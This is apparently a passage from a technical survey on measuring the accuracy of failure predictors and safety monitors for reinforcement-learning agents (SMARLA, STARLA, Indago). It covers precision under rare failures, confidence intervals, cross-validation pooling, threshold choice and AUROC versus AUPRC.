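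| What has to reach 50% | Mountain-Car | Cart-Pole | Highway Driving | Highway Driving, visit counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper end of the interval | step 21, 2 false | step 41, 11 false | step 4.0, 46 false | step 6.2, 67 false |
| Predicted probability | step 33, 1 false | step 49, 2 false | step 4.2, 40 false | step 6.7, 51 false |
| Lower end of the interval | step 44, 1 false | step 57, 0 false | step 3.6, 38 false | step 6.4, 39 false |

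Zolfagharian and colleagues prefer the upper end in all three problems. In Mountain-Car, using it is clearly worthwhile, because alarms come 12 steps earlier with only one extra false alarm. In Highway Driving, alarms come only about a seventh of a step earlier with six extra false alarms, so using it is not worthwhile unless it also catches more collisions.

In any given episode, the lower end can't reach 50% before the upper end does, yet it appears to be the fastest rule in Highway Driving. This is probably because the averages cover only the collisions that each rule caught, so a rule that misses the slow, difficult cases looks faster. With the upper end, alarms came an average of 74 steps before the violation in Mountain-Car, 104 in Cart-Pole and 3 in Highway Driving.

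The driving monitor had 8 false alarms at step 10, but 40 or 46 over whole episodes. The figure of 40 is probably the fairer comparison, because the scores at step 10 match those that Zolfagharian and colleagues later give for the predicted probability. An episode counts as a false alarm if the probability reaches the threshold at any step, even if it falls back at the next one. In most of the 40 episodes, the probability was evidently below 50% at step 10 and above it at some other step.

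How quickly false alarms accumulate depends on how similar successive predictions are. At step 10, 8 of the 941 safe episodes (0.85%) were above the threshold. If each of 30 steps had an independent 0.85% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one over a whole drive would be 1 − 0.9915^30, or about 23%. If the same episodes were above the threshold at every step, the rate over a whole drive would still be 0.85%. The actual rate, 4.3%, is between these because consecutive predictions use nearly the same row of visited groups.

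This is why a monitor can have a high F1 at one step and still be poor overall. Under the upper-end rule, the version with visit counts reached a macro F1 of 94% by step 25, compared with 85% for the simpler version, but it raised 67 false alarms over whole episodes, compared with 46. Requiring two consecutive steps above the threshold would remove isolated spikes, but it would also use up one of the three steps of warning that the monitor gives on average.

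Precision over whole episodes also depends on how many collisions the monitor caught. Zolfagharian and colleagues say that it "ultimately" predicted 40 of the 59, but don't specify whether this includes alarms that later subsided. With 40 caught and 46 false alarms, precision is 47%. If the monitor had raised an alarm at some point before each of the 59 collisions, precision would be 56%. In both cases, roughly half of the alarms would be false, compared with one in five at step 10.

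The monitor catches 40 collisions and classifies 935 of 1,000 episodes correctly, an accuracy of 93.5%. A monitor that never raises an alarm has a higher accuracy, 94.1%.

### How precision depends on the failure share

Recall and the false-positive rate determine how far precision falls as failures become rarer.

Take N episodes with a failure share of π. There are Nπ unsafe episodes, and a monitor with recall r flags rNπ of them. There are N(1 − π) safe episodes, and with a false-positive rate f it flags fN(1 − π) of those. Dividing the unsafe flagged episodes by all flagged episodes cancels N:

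precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

The formula is easier to interpret as odds. The odds that a flagged episode is unsafe are (r/f) × π/(1 − π), where π/(1 − π) is the odds that an episode is unsafe before anyone looks at the monitor. An alarm therefore multiplies the odds by r/f. For the driving monitor, r is about 0.68 and f is about 0.049, so an alarm multiplies the odds of a collision by about 14. This makes an alarm useful evidence, but if collisions are very rare, the odds of one are still small after an alarm.

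| Failure share | Precision | F1, unsafe class | Accuracy | False alarms per failure caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93% | 0.79 | 82% | 0.07 |
| 5.9% | 47% | 0.55 | 93.5% | 1.1 |
| 0.1% | 1.4% | 0.027 | 95% | 72 |
| 1 in 110,000 | 0.013% | 0.00025 | 95% | about 7,900 |

The monitor is the same in every row. Its precision would be 93% on a balanced dataset, but with a policy that fails once in 1,000 runs, 72 of every 73 alarms would be false. As failures become rarer, precision falls but accuracy rises, because almost all episodes are safe and the monitor correctly labels 95% of those.

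If a designer has added failures to the test set, precision and F1 apply only to that set. Recall and the false-positive rate are usually about the same in use, so the formula can use them to give the precision for the share of failures expected there. This assumes that the added failures resemble those that occur naturally. It also assumes that both rates stay the same as the policy improves, which is doubtful. A better policy has probably stopped making its most obvious mistakes, so its remaining failures may well be harder to predict.

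If only 0.1% of episodes were failures and recall stayed at 68%, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 4.9% to 0.07% for even half the alarms to be correct. By the rule of three, showing that a monitor achieves this rate would take about 4,400 safe test episodes without a false alarm. Safe episodes are therefore useful for testing a monitor for rare failures.

### How uncertain the scores are

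The monitor caught 40 of 59 collisions, so its estimated recall is 68%, with a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval of about 54% to 79%. It might therefore miss anywhere from about a fifth to nearly half of collisions. In Cart-Pole, it caught all 99 violations, but the interval runs from about 96% to 100%, so it might still miss one in 27.

To estimate recall to within 5 percentage points, we can set 1.96 standard errors equal to 0.05 and solve for the number of unsafe episodes m:

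m = 1.96² r(1 − r)/0.05²

For a recall of 68%, m is about 330. Random execution would need about 5,700 test episodes to produce that many failures at the driving policy's failure share, and over 330,000 at a failure share of 0.1%. These test episodes are in addition to the episodes used for training.

Precision is the proportion of flagged episodes that are unsafe. If 40 of 86 alarms were correct, its 95% Wilson interval is 36% to 57%. This interval applies only at the test set's failure share. To project precision to another share, a tester has to include the uncertainty in both recall, r, and the false-alarm rate, f, in the formula. At a failure share of 0.1%, treating the logarithm of r/f as normally distributed gives an interval of about 1.0% to 1.9%. Most of this uncertainty comes from f, because its estimate, based on 46 false alarms, has a larger relative error than the estimate of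 recall, based on 40 catches out of 59.

A confidence interval for F1 is awkward to calculate because the number of caught failures appears in both the numerator and the denominator of F1. The usual solution is the percentile bootstrap, which Berrar describes in an article on performance measures. The tester resamples the 1,000 test episodes several thousand times, computes F1 each time, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

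For the monitor at step 10, with 33 caught, 26 missed and 8 false alarms, this gives an interval of roughly 0.54 to 0.76 around an F1 of 0.66. A hand calculation gives nearly the same interval. Of the 67 episodes that were unsafe, flagged or both, 33 were both. If J is this fraction, F1 = 2J/(1 + J). J is an ordinary proportion, so we can compute its Wilson interval, which is 0.38 to 0.61. Converting both ends gives an F1 of 0.55 to 0.76.

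The bootstrap cannot produce an error that the test set does not contain. If a monitor caught 99 of 99 violations, every resample also has a recall of 100%, and the interval has no width. The Wald interval has the same fault when no episode fails. Very small counts can also leave recall undefined in some resamples. With three unsafe episodes among 1,000, about 5% of resamples contain none. In both cases the exact interval for recall is safer.

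The tester should resample whole episodes, because the steps within an episode are not independent. To compare two monitors on the same test episodes, the tester should score both on each resample and record the difference. The macro F1 scores of 82.1% and 82.9% at step 10 are too close to rank the two driving monitors from their separate intervals. A paired comparison would be more precise, but it requires the predictions for each episode, which summary scores don't include.

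These intervals all treat the forest as fixed, so they don't include the variation from training. Another set of 222 unsafe training drives would have produced a different forest.

### Pooling counts across folds

Cross-validation produces a separate result for each part of the data, or fold, and the designer can combine these results into one F1 in more than one way. In *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies* (2010), Forman and Scholz use a text classifier tested on 1,504 documents, 15 of them positive, to show how much the choice matters.

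| Fold | Positives | Caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 80% | 89% |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 24% | 38% |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 38% | 50% |

Averaging the F1 scores of the four folds gives 69%. Averaging precision and recall over the folds and then computing F1 from those averages gives 73%. Adding up the counts across folds gives 14 unsafe episodes caught, 1 missed and 19 false alarms, for an F1 of 58%. All three methods appear in published work, and papers often don't specify which one.

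Forman and Scholz simulated ten-fold cross-validation a million times for a classifier with a known F1. Computing F1 from the counts pooled across folds was almost unbiased, and they recommend it. Averaging the folds' F1 scores gave estimates that were too low. F1 is a concave function of the number of positives caught, so catching one fewer than expected lowers a fold's score more than catching one extra raises it. The bias is largest when each fold has only one or two positives.

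When the classifier flags nothing in a fold, precision is 0/0 and therefore undefined. In another of their examples, one of four folds had no flagged documents. The pooled F1 was 77%, while the average F1 across folds was 67% with that fold counted as zero and 89% with it left out. Leaving the fold out discards the classifier's worst result. Counting it as zero favours classifiers that flag something in every fold, even if that means more false alarms.

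If Zolfagharian and colleagues' 222 unsafe driving episodes were split into five folds, each would contain about 44, and the choice would hardly matter. With ten unsafe episodes, the choice could easily determine which monitor looks best.

### Choosing a threshold

Lowering the alarm threshold never reduces recall or the false-positive rate, but it can raise or lower precision. Precision moves towards the proportion of failures among the newly flagged episodes. If the monitor ranks episodes well, the newly flagged episodes are less likely to fail than those already flagged, so precision usually falls.

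Zolfagharian and colleagues tried thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. At 25%, the monitor raised alarms earlier but more of them were false. At 75%, it raised fewer false alarms but missed more violations and predicted the rest later. They chose 50% as the best compromise and recommend that others repeat the comparison for their own agent. However, they compared thresholds and decision rules on the same 1,000 episodes they used to calculate the reported scores. This makes the scores optimistic, though probably only slightly, because they compared so few options.

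If the predicted probabilities are calibrated, a threshold of 50% minimizes the total number of errors, counting a missed collision and a false alarm equally. The threshold that maximizes F1 is usually lower. F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), and its denominator equals the number of unsafe episodes plus the number of flagged ones. Flagging one more episode that is unsafe with probability q adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, 2q to the numerator. This raises F1 if 2q is greater than the current F1, so the best threshold is half the best achievable F1. That is about 33% if the best F1 is near 0.66, and 5% if it is 0.1.

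F1 is unnecessary if the losses from a missed collision, M, and a false alarm, A, are known. Flagging an episode whose collision probability is q avoids an expected loss of qM and adds one of (1 − q)A, so an alarm is worthwhile when q is above A/(A + M). If a missed collision is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be about 4.8%. This too requires calibrated probabilities, which a forest trained on complete episodes may not give when applied to partial ones.

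Another common approach is to fix the number of alarms. *VAE-Inf* (2026), which proposes a classifier for imbalanced data, flags as many cases as there are in the minority class, which means the top 0.17% on a credit-card fraud dataset. The number of false alarms then equals the number of misses, so precision, recall and F1 are equal. This allows a fair comparison of methods that produce scores on different scales. It makes little sense as a rule for operation, because the share of failures doesn't determine how many alarms an operator can handle.

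### ROC curves against precision-recall curves

Scores change with the threshold, so researchers often plot them across all thresholds. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate. A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. The area under each curve (AUROC or AUPRC) summarizes it in one number.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe episode gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. It is 0.5 for random guessing, whatever the failure share. AUPRC is precision averaged over all levels of recall. For random guessing it equals the failure share, which is 0.059 in the driving test.

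Researchers have disagreed for years about which curve suits imbalanced data. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that readers of ROC plots tend to misjudge how reliable a classifier's positive predictions are. In their example, a classifier has a recall of 0.6 and a false-positive rate of 0.4 on each of two datasets of 20 cases. Its point on the ROC plot is therefore the same for both, but its precision is 0.6 when ten cases are positive and 0.33 when five are.

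The effect is far stronger for rare failures. A monitor with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2% sits close to the top left corner of a ROC plot, where a perfect classifier would be, but if one episode in 1,000 is unsafe, only 4.3% of the monitor's alarms are correct.

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, reply that this is not a defect of the ROC curve. They simulated classifiers on 10,000 cases with ratios of positives to negatives of 1:1, 1:9 and 1:99. Each classifier's AUROC stayed the same across the ratios, while its AUPRC changed drastically. At the same ROC point, precision was 0.87 at 1:9 and 0.39 at 1:99. They point out that anyone who knows the share of failures can compute precision from the ROC curve.

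Subtracting the score of random guessing from AUPRC, or dividing AUPRC by that score, did not correct for imbalance, because the effect of imbalance depends on the shape of the precision-recall curve. AUPRC is therefore a bad way to compare monitors for policies with different failure rates. A higher AUPRC in Cart-Pole than in Highway Driving could reflect Cart-Pole's larger share of failures (9.9% versus 5.9%) rather than a better monitor.

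On the same test set, AUROC and AUPRC can rank two monitors differently only if the monitors' curves cross. At a given recall and failure share, a lower false-positive rate always means higher precision. A monitor with the lower false-positive rate at every level of recall therefore has both the higher ROC curve and the higher precision-recall curve. *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) proves that the ideal ranking has the lowest false-positive rate at every level of recall. This ranking orders cases by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a case is among positives than among negatives.

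McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, work out what each area rewards in such cases. Let t be the score of a randomly chosen positive case, FPR(t) the false-positive rate with the threshold at t, and P(t) the fraction of all cases that score above t. Then

AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) E[FPR(t)/P(t)]

where E is the average over positive cases. The important difference is the division by P(t). Few cases score above a high threshold, so P(t) is small there and false positives near the top of the ranking weigh heavily in AUPRC. AUROC gives them the same weight everywhere.

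Suppose a monitor ranks ten episodes by risk, and the two unsafe ones are in places 2 and 8. Of the 16 pairs of a safe and an unsafe episode, it ranks the unsafe one as riskier in 9, so AUROC is 0.56. AUPRC, computed as the mean precision at the two unsafe episodes, is (1/2 + 2/8)/2, or 0.375. Moving the first unsafe episode from place 2 to 1, or the second from 8 to 7, corrects one pair and raises AUROC to 0.625. But the first change raises AUPRC to 0.625, while the second raises it only to 0.39.

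McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUROC and AUPRC should depend on how the model will be used, not on class imbalance. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are expensive and only the highest-scoring cases matter, for example when choosing molecules for laboratory tests. They recommend AUROC when missed cases are the main concern, as in screening, because the positives that get missed are those with low scores. They also recommend AUROC for comparing models whose eventual use is unknown.

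Their literature search found 424 papers that call AUPRC better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited nothing for the claim, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make it. The paper cited most often discusses the curves but never says that one area should replace the other.

They also warn that AUPRC can favour groups in which positives are common. In a simulation with one group 5% positive and another 1% positive, choosing improvements by AUPRC mainly helped the first group, and under one procedure the ranking within the second got worse. The evidence from four real datasets was mixed where the groups had similar rates. If collisions are five times as common on wet roads as on dry ones, a designer who selects driving monitors by AUPRC may end up with one that is good on wet roads and mediocre on dry ones.

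Recent papers disagree about whether AUROC or AUPRC is the better measure. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) favors AUROC and finds no grounds for calling it misleading. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025), which covers predicting missing connections in networks, favors AUPRC and found that the two measures often ranked methods quite differently at an imbalance of 1:10. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) says AUROC can be deceptive under severe imbalance.

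For rare failures, AUROC isn't inflated, but most of the area it measures is at thresholds that no operator would use. If one episode in 1,000 is unsafe, a false-positive rate of 10% limits precision to 1% even with perfect recall, and nine tenths of the ROC plot's width is at higher false-positive rates. Richardson and colleagues suggest computing the area only up to a chosen false-positive rate, such as 10%. For a policy that rarely fails, the limit would have to be much lower.

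*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both areas for problems in which the proportion of alarms that are false must stay under control, and instead maximizes recall subject to a cap on that proportion. This is closer to the decision an operator faces, because an operator who can tolerate nine false alarms for every real one wants to know how many failures the monitor will catch within that limit. The cap has to apply at the failure share expected in use, so a tester with an enriched dataset must first convert it into a limit on the false-positive rate. At a share of 0.1% and a recall of 68%, nine false alarms per real one correspond to a false-positive rate of about 0.6%, an eighth of the driving monitor's rate.

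AUROC and F1 need different treatment in cross-validation. Forman and Scholz recommend computing AUROC in each fold and averaging the results, because models trained on different folds may put their scores on different scales. In one of their examples, the four folds had AUROCs of 96%, 91%, 94% and 87%, averaging 92%. Sorting the scores from all four folds into a single list gave an AUROC of 80%, although the ranking within each fold was unchanged.

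## Adding unsafe episodes from the agent's training phase: STARLA

An agent fails often while it is learning, and engineers usually log its training episodes anyway. If the finished agent rarely fails, these logs are an easy source of unsafe episodes. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022, revised 2023) uses them in STARLA, a program that searches for episodes in which a trained agent fails. STARLA's failure predictor, much like SMARLA's, is a random forest that uses the Q-value state groups an episode visited. It learns from both random executions of the final agent and episodes from the training phase.

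The test problems were Cart-Pole and Mountain Car, with the same safety rules as in SMARLA. The Cart-Pole agent was weaker than SMARLA's: its episodes averaged 124 steps, compared with 193.

### Which training episodes to take

An agent can fail during training for reasons that no longer apply to the finished policy. It sometimes takes random actions to explore, which the final agent doesn't do. Its network is also still changing, so an early failure may come from a mistake that later training removed. Zolfagharian and colleagues therefore favour late episodes. If the log contains n episodes in order, they select episode i with probability

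P(i) = i / (1 + 2 + … + n)

With five episodes the sum is 15, so the probabilities are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15, or about 7%, 13%, 20%, 27% and 33%. In a long log, the second half supplies three quarters of the selected episodes and the last tenth supplies 19%.

The preference for later episodes is mild, and even milder among unsafe episodes, because early episodes fail more often. For example, if the failure probability fell steadily from 80% to 10% over the log, the first half would supply 25% of the selected episodes but 42% of the selected failures.

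The rule also counts episodes rather than training steps. Early in training, a Cart-Pole agent drops the pole quickly, so its episodes are short. If episode length rose steadily from 20 steps to 124, the middle episode of the log would come after only 32% of the training steps.

Even the last training episodes may not match the final policy. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) found that an agent's preferred action changes in a large fraction of states within a handful of learning updates. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how each update on a small batch of data also shifts the network's outputs for states outside the batch. Schaul and colleagues observed policy churn in DQN agents playing Atari games. STARLA's agents also use DQN, but their tasks, Cart-Pole and Mountain Car, are much simpler.

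A tester with access to the final agent can check for a mismatch without simulation by giving the agent the logged states and counting how often it chooses the logged action. If the actions match at every step, the final agent could have produced the same episode.

### How many logged failures still occur

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, measured how well outcomes logged during training hold for the final agent. They used the training logs of three agents: one parks a car, one keeps a simulated humanoid upright, and one drives a car around a track (DonkeyCar). They re-ran most of the logged starting conditions with the final agent and compared the outcomes with the logged ones. The last two rows of the table are approximate because they are calculated from the published counts and rounded failure rates.

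| | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting conditions re-run | 4,547 | 10,658 | 5,162 |
| Failed in the log, passed when re-run | 71 | 439 | 227 |
| Passed in the log, failed when re-run | 20 | 406 | 291 |
| Failure rate in the log | 2.6% | 7.0% | 11.5% |
| Failure rate of the final agent | 1.4% | 6.6% | 12.8% |
| Logged failures that failed again | 39% | 41% | 62% |
| Logged passes that failed when re-run | 0.5% | 4.1% | 6.4% |

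In Parking, the final agent passed about 60% of the episodes logged as failures. Only 2% of all outcomes changed because nearly all logged episodes were safe. In Humanoid, a similar proportion of failures disappeared, but almost as many new ones appeared, so the overall failure rate barely changed. The failure rate in DonkeyCar rose, so a training log can also make an agent look safer than it is.

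Some of these changes may have nothing to do with the older policy. If the simulator is random, the same agent can pass and then fail from the same start. Running the final agent twice from each start would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

The logs are still very useful for finding failures. A start that failed in the Parking log was more than 80 times as likely to fail again as one that passed, and in the other two problems it was about ten times as likely.

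Xu and colleagues' predictor, trained on logged outcomes, also ranked starts by risk almost as well on the new labels as on the old ones. Its AUROC was 0.83 on the old labels and 0.82 on the new ones for Parking, 0.81 and 0.80 for Humanoid, and 0.83 on both for DonkeyCar. Apparently the predictor learned which starts are difficult, and most of those stayed difficult.

This supports STARLA less strongly because its predictor uses the whole episode, including states that only an older agent might reach. Running the final agent from the same starting state would solve that problem, but it would require one simulator run per episode. If the original failure came from an unlucky exploratory action, the new run is also no different from an ordinary episode.

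### The mixed dataset

The table shows the data that Zolfagharian and colleagues used for the predictor.

| | Cart-Pole | Mountain Car |
|---|---|---|
| Random executions of the final agent | 1,500 | 1,862 |
| Episodes from the training phase | 611 | 398 |
| Unsafe episodes | 733 | 456 |
| Safe episodes | 1,378 | 1,804 |
| Failure share of the mixed set | 35% | 20% |
| Failure share of random executions | 33% | 13% |

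The last row comes from the STARLA paper's comparison with random testing. It implies that about 494 of the random Cart-Pole episodes were unsafe, so the training phase supplied about 239 of the 733 failures. For Mountain Car, it supplied about 210 of 456.

The training episodes therefore hardly changed the share of failures in the Cart-Pole data, and the predictor would have had plenty of failures to learn from without them. As Zolfagharian acknowledges, failures are relatively common in these problems because the reward does little to prevent them. The experiments can't show how well the method works for a policy that rarely fails, for which the extra failures would matter most.

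If failures are rare, a predictor could learn to recognize which episodes came from the training phase instead of which are dangerous. Suppose the final Cart-Pole agent failed once in 1,000 runs. The 1,500 random episodes would contain one or two failures, while the training phase would supply 239. A predictor that flagged every training-phase episode would have a recall of about 99% and a precision of 39% on the mixed data. But it would flag none of the final agent's episodes, so it would be useless for predicting that agent's failures.

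STARLA's data reduce this risk because they include safe training episodes as well as unsafe ones. Scoring the predictor separately on random executions would detect the problem.

### Precision and recall on the mixed data

Zolfagharian and colleagues trained the forest on a random 70% of the mixed set and tested it on the rest. They tried ten bucket widths for grouping states in Cart-Pole and fourteen in Mountain Car. In Cart-Pole, the best precision and recall were both 97%, with 1,035 state groups. In Mountain Car, both were 99%, and the version they chose had 93 groups.

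They don't say how they averaged these scores over the two classes, but recall equals accuracy in all 24 rows of their results, so the figures are almost certainly weighted averages.

With the finest grouping in Cart-Pole, accuracy is 63%, precision 39% and recall 63%. A predictor that labels every episode safe would get the same scores on a test set in which 62.6% of episodes are safe. Its weighted precision would be 0.626 × 0.626, or 39%, if the undefined precision on unsafe episodes counts as zero.

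For Mountain Car, the finest grouping gives a precision of 84% and a recall of 79%. A single correct alarm, with no false ones, would be enough to produce these numbers. It would raise precision on the unsafe class from zero to 100%, and the weighted average precision from 63% to 84%.

The best predictors were much better than this. An accuracy of 97% on about 633 Cart-Pole test episodes leaves roughly 19 errors. Even if every error were a missed failure, recall on the 220 or so unsafe episodes would still be about 91%. The same calculation for Mountain Car gives about 95%. These are good scores, but they apply to the mixed set, where 29% of the Cart-Pole episodes came from the training phase.

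Zolfagharian and colleagues also report that Cart-Pole accuracy decreased when the training set had fewer than 670 episodes. A set of 670 episodes contains about 230 failures if it has the same share of failures as the full set. That is a high requirement for a predictor of rare failures, although the experiment varied the total number of episodes, not the number of failures alone.

### The search and its comparison with random testing

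STARLA uses the predictor to guide a genetic algorithm. The algorithm starts with a population of episodes from random executions, then repeatedly recombines and alters them and keeps the most promising ones. An episode is promising if its reward is low, its predicted failure probability is high, or the agent rated its two best actions almost equally.

STARLA combines two episodes by cutting them at states from the same Q-value group and swapping their endings, without running the simulator. It also makes small changes to individual states, such as the angle of the pole, and runs the altered episodes. After at most ten generations, it executes the best candidates and keeps those that fail.

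Zolfagharian and colleagues compared STARLA with random testing at an equal budget, measured in episodes executed. In one scenario, the 1,500 random episodes in STARLA's initial population do not count towards the budget, either because a supplier has already provided them or because they are simulations, which are easier to run than the real tests on hardware. In the other, these episodes count towards the budget, and any failures among them count towards STARLA's total.

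They ran the search 20 times for each problem. For random testing, they drew 100 sets of the same size, with replacement, from a pool of random executions. The table gives the average number of unsafe episodes found.

| | Budget | STARLA | Random testing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole, initial episodes free | 5,441 | 2,367 | 1,789 | 578 (+32%) |
| Cart-Pole, initial episodes charged | 6,941 | 2,861 | 2,291 | 570 (+25%) |
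| Mountain Car, initial episodes free | 2,948 | 466 | 390 | 76 (+19%) |
| Mountain Car, initial episodes charged | 4,448 | 657 | 591 | 66 (+11%) |

All four differences were statistically significant, with p-values far below 0.01. But the 100 random sets came from the same pool, so they are not independent experiments, and drawing more sets would lower the p-values without adding any new episodes.

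Comparing each difference with the expected variation in random testing is more informative. The number of failures in 5,441 random Cart-Pole episodes would have a standard deviation of about 35, so a difference of 578 is far too large to be due to chance. For Mountain Car, with the initial episodes counted, the difference is 66 and the standard deviation is about 23, which is decent evidence of a small advantage, provided the pool was large.

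The Mountain Car budget includes 1,500 random episodes, although the predictor learned from 1,862. Including the other 362 in both methods' budgets would add roughly 48 failures to each total and leave the difference almost unchanged.

Fewer candidates failed than the predictor's scores might suggest. STARLA executed an average of 5,313 final candidates in Cart-Pole, and at most 2,367 of them (45%) failed. In Mountain Car, at most 17% of 2,809 candidates failed. Some candidates were selected for low reward or indecision rather than a high predicted failure probability, and others were spliced episodes that the agent couldn't reproduce. A search also tends to select episodes for which the predictor is wrongly confident.

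Even some of the confirmed failures are debatable. When the agent deviated from a candidate episode during the final execution, STARLA replaced the state the agent observed with the one from the candidate and checked whether the agent then chose the expected action. Zolfagharian and colleagues defend this by arguing that real sensors are imperfect and that the two states were similar. In Cart-Pole, 94% of the pairs of states had a cosine distance below 0.25.

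That criterion is loose, because a cosine distance of 0.25 corresponds to an angle of 41 degrees between the two state vectors, and the measure ignores their length. Doubling the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rotation speed would give a distance of zero. Some of the failures may therefore depend on observations that the agent would not have received in an ordinary run.

### Why a count of failures is not a failure rate

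Random testing found unsafe episodes in 33% of Cart-Pole runs, and that fraction is a plain Monte Carlo estimate of p. STARLA found them in 44% of the runs it executed, not counting the initial episodes. Both methods tested the same policy, so the higher figure reflects STARLA's search.

The gap is much larger when failures are rarer or the search is better. Xu and colleagues used each method to propose 50 tests for the parking agent. Their best combination found an average of 14.5 new failures (29%), while random sampling found 0.5 (1%). *FairTest* (2026) searches for unfair outcomes among cooperating agents. For one agent configuration, its search found an average of 1,127 failures, compared with 84 for random testing with the same number of episodes.

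*FATE-VLA* (2026), a test generator for robot policies that take camera images and written instructions, uses "failure rate" for the failures found over 200 generated tests. The term can mislead readers because only the random baseline's failure rate estimates how often the policy fails, and only for the distribution from which that baseline draws its tests.

A genetic algorithm can also produce many episodes with the same ending, so 2,367 failures may represent far fewer distinct problems. Xu and colleagues found that searches starting from logged failures often reproduced them. They therefore count a failure as new only if its starting condition, rounded to four decimal places, differs from that of every logged failure. This rule still counts tiny variations as new, so they also group failures by how the episode unfolded.

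Weighting can't turn STARLA's failures into an estimate of p. Importance sampling requires each episode's probability under both the search and the stated distribution, and a genetic algorithm doesn't provide the first. The probabilities of selecting episodes from the training log are known exactly, but correcting for them would only recover the average failure rate during training, because the episodes come from older policies.

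### Which data to use for what

The estimate of p should come only from random executions of the final agent. The mixed set would overstate p slightly in Cart-Pole (35% instead of 33%) and by about half in Mountain Car (20% instead of 13%). If the Cart-Pole agent failed once in 1,000 runs, about 11% of the episodes in the mixed set would still be failures, more than 100 times the true rate.

The tester should also base the predictor's final scores on random episodes that were not used to train it or choose its settings. These should be set aside before anything is added from the log or the search. Everything else can go into the training set, including old failures, failures from the search and the remaining random episodes. The predicted failure probabilities will then be too high for ordinary use and need correcting.

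Measuring recall on rare failures therefore still takes many random runs. The tester could re-run logged failures and add them to a second test set, but would have to report the result on that set separately, because those failures may be easier or harder to predict than the ones that occur in use.

STARLA's last experiment shows how scores from an enriched dataset can be misleading. Zolfagharian and colleagues trained decision trees to describe the conditions under which the agents fail, using equal numbers of unsafe episodes from the search and safe episodes from random executions. The median F1 was 98.85% in Cart-Pole and 94.75% in Mountain Car, but a tree could score well by distinguishing searched episodes from random ones. Cross-validation wouldn't reveal this, since the unsafe episodes in every fold come from the search and the safe ones don't, and spliced episodes with a common ending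 can end up in both the training and test data.

At least one of the rules seems to describe a real danger. It applies when the cart is near the right edge of the track and the pole leans strongly to the right, so the agent has to push the cart off the track to keep the pole up. Testing the trees on the random Cart-Pole episodes, about 494 of which were unsafe, would show how many of the other rules are equally sound.

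## Class weights, oversampling and corrected probabilities: Indago

STARLA's predictor needs a complete episode to rate its risk. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) introduces Indago, a program that predicts risk from the starting configuration alone. Indago trains a small neural network on the agent's training log, where each entry records a starting configuration and whether the agent failed or succeeded. The network can rate a new configuration without running the simulator. Indago searches for configurations with a high predicted risk and runs the trained agent only on those.

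Failures are scarce in the later part of such a log, so Biagiola and Tonella gave them extra weight in training. Weighting is a common way to handle class imbalance, but it changes what the predicted probabilities mean.

### Three agents and their logs

Xu and colleagues later used the same three tasks as Indago. In Parking, a car has to reach one of 20 spots, and it fails if it hits a parked car or runs out of time. A configuration is 24 numbers: the target spot, the car's heading, its two coordinates, and a 0 or 1 for each spot showing whether it is occupied. In Humanoid, a two-legged robot starts with slightly varied joint positions and speeds (47 numbers) and fails if it falls within 300 steps. In Driving, a car steers by camera along a track described by 24 numbers and fails if it leaves the road.

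The table gives the size of each log and the scores of the best classifier. The failure shares and F1 scores are calculated from the published figures.

| | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training episodes | 8,789 | 6,965 | 11,274 |
| Failures after the first 30% of episodes | 206 | 270 | 194 |
| Failure share after the first 30% | 3.3% | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| Precision | 24% | 62% | 25% |
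| Recall | 17% | 48% | 12% |
| F1 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.16 |

Biagiola and Tonella tried nine cut-offs for discarding early episodes and four network depths, and trained ten networks for each combination. They chose the combination with the highest precision among those with a recall of at least 10%. They cared more about precision than recall because every false alarm wastes a simulator run, while missing a failure matters little if the search finds others.

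These scores are unreliable. The Parking test set has only about 835 episodes, so a recall of 17% probably means that the classifier caught fewer than ten failures. If Biagiola and Tonella compared all 36 combinations on the test set, as their description suggests, the best combination's scores are also too high. They removed only the first 5% of the log before drawing the test set, so it includes failures from an agent that had barely begun to learn.

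### How many failures the search found

Each method proposed 100 configurations for the finished agent. The table gives the number that failed, averaged over ten repetitions.

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random configurations | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Riskiest of many random configurations | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Indago, hill climbing | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Indago, genetic algorithm | 27 | 4 | 42 |
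| Re-running logged failures | 31 | 1 | 13 |

The second method, from DeepMind, draws random configurations for a few seconds and runs the agent on the one the classifier rates riskiest. The two versions of Indago shown here start from logged failures and alter them repeatedly, each time changing the number the predicted risk is most sensitive to.

Biagiola and Tonella report that Indago finds 50% more failures than DeepMind's method. This figure is for the version of Indago that uses hill climbing, which they prefer because it found more varied failures. The two methods tied in Parking, so the advantage comes entirely from Humanoid and Driving. Re-running old failures beat both versions of Indago in Parking, so a tester should try that before training a classifier.

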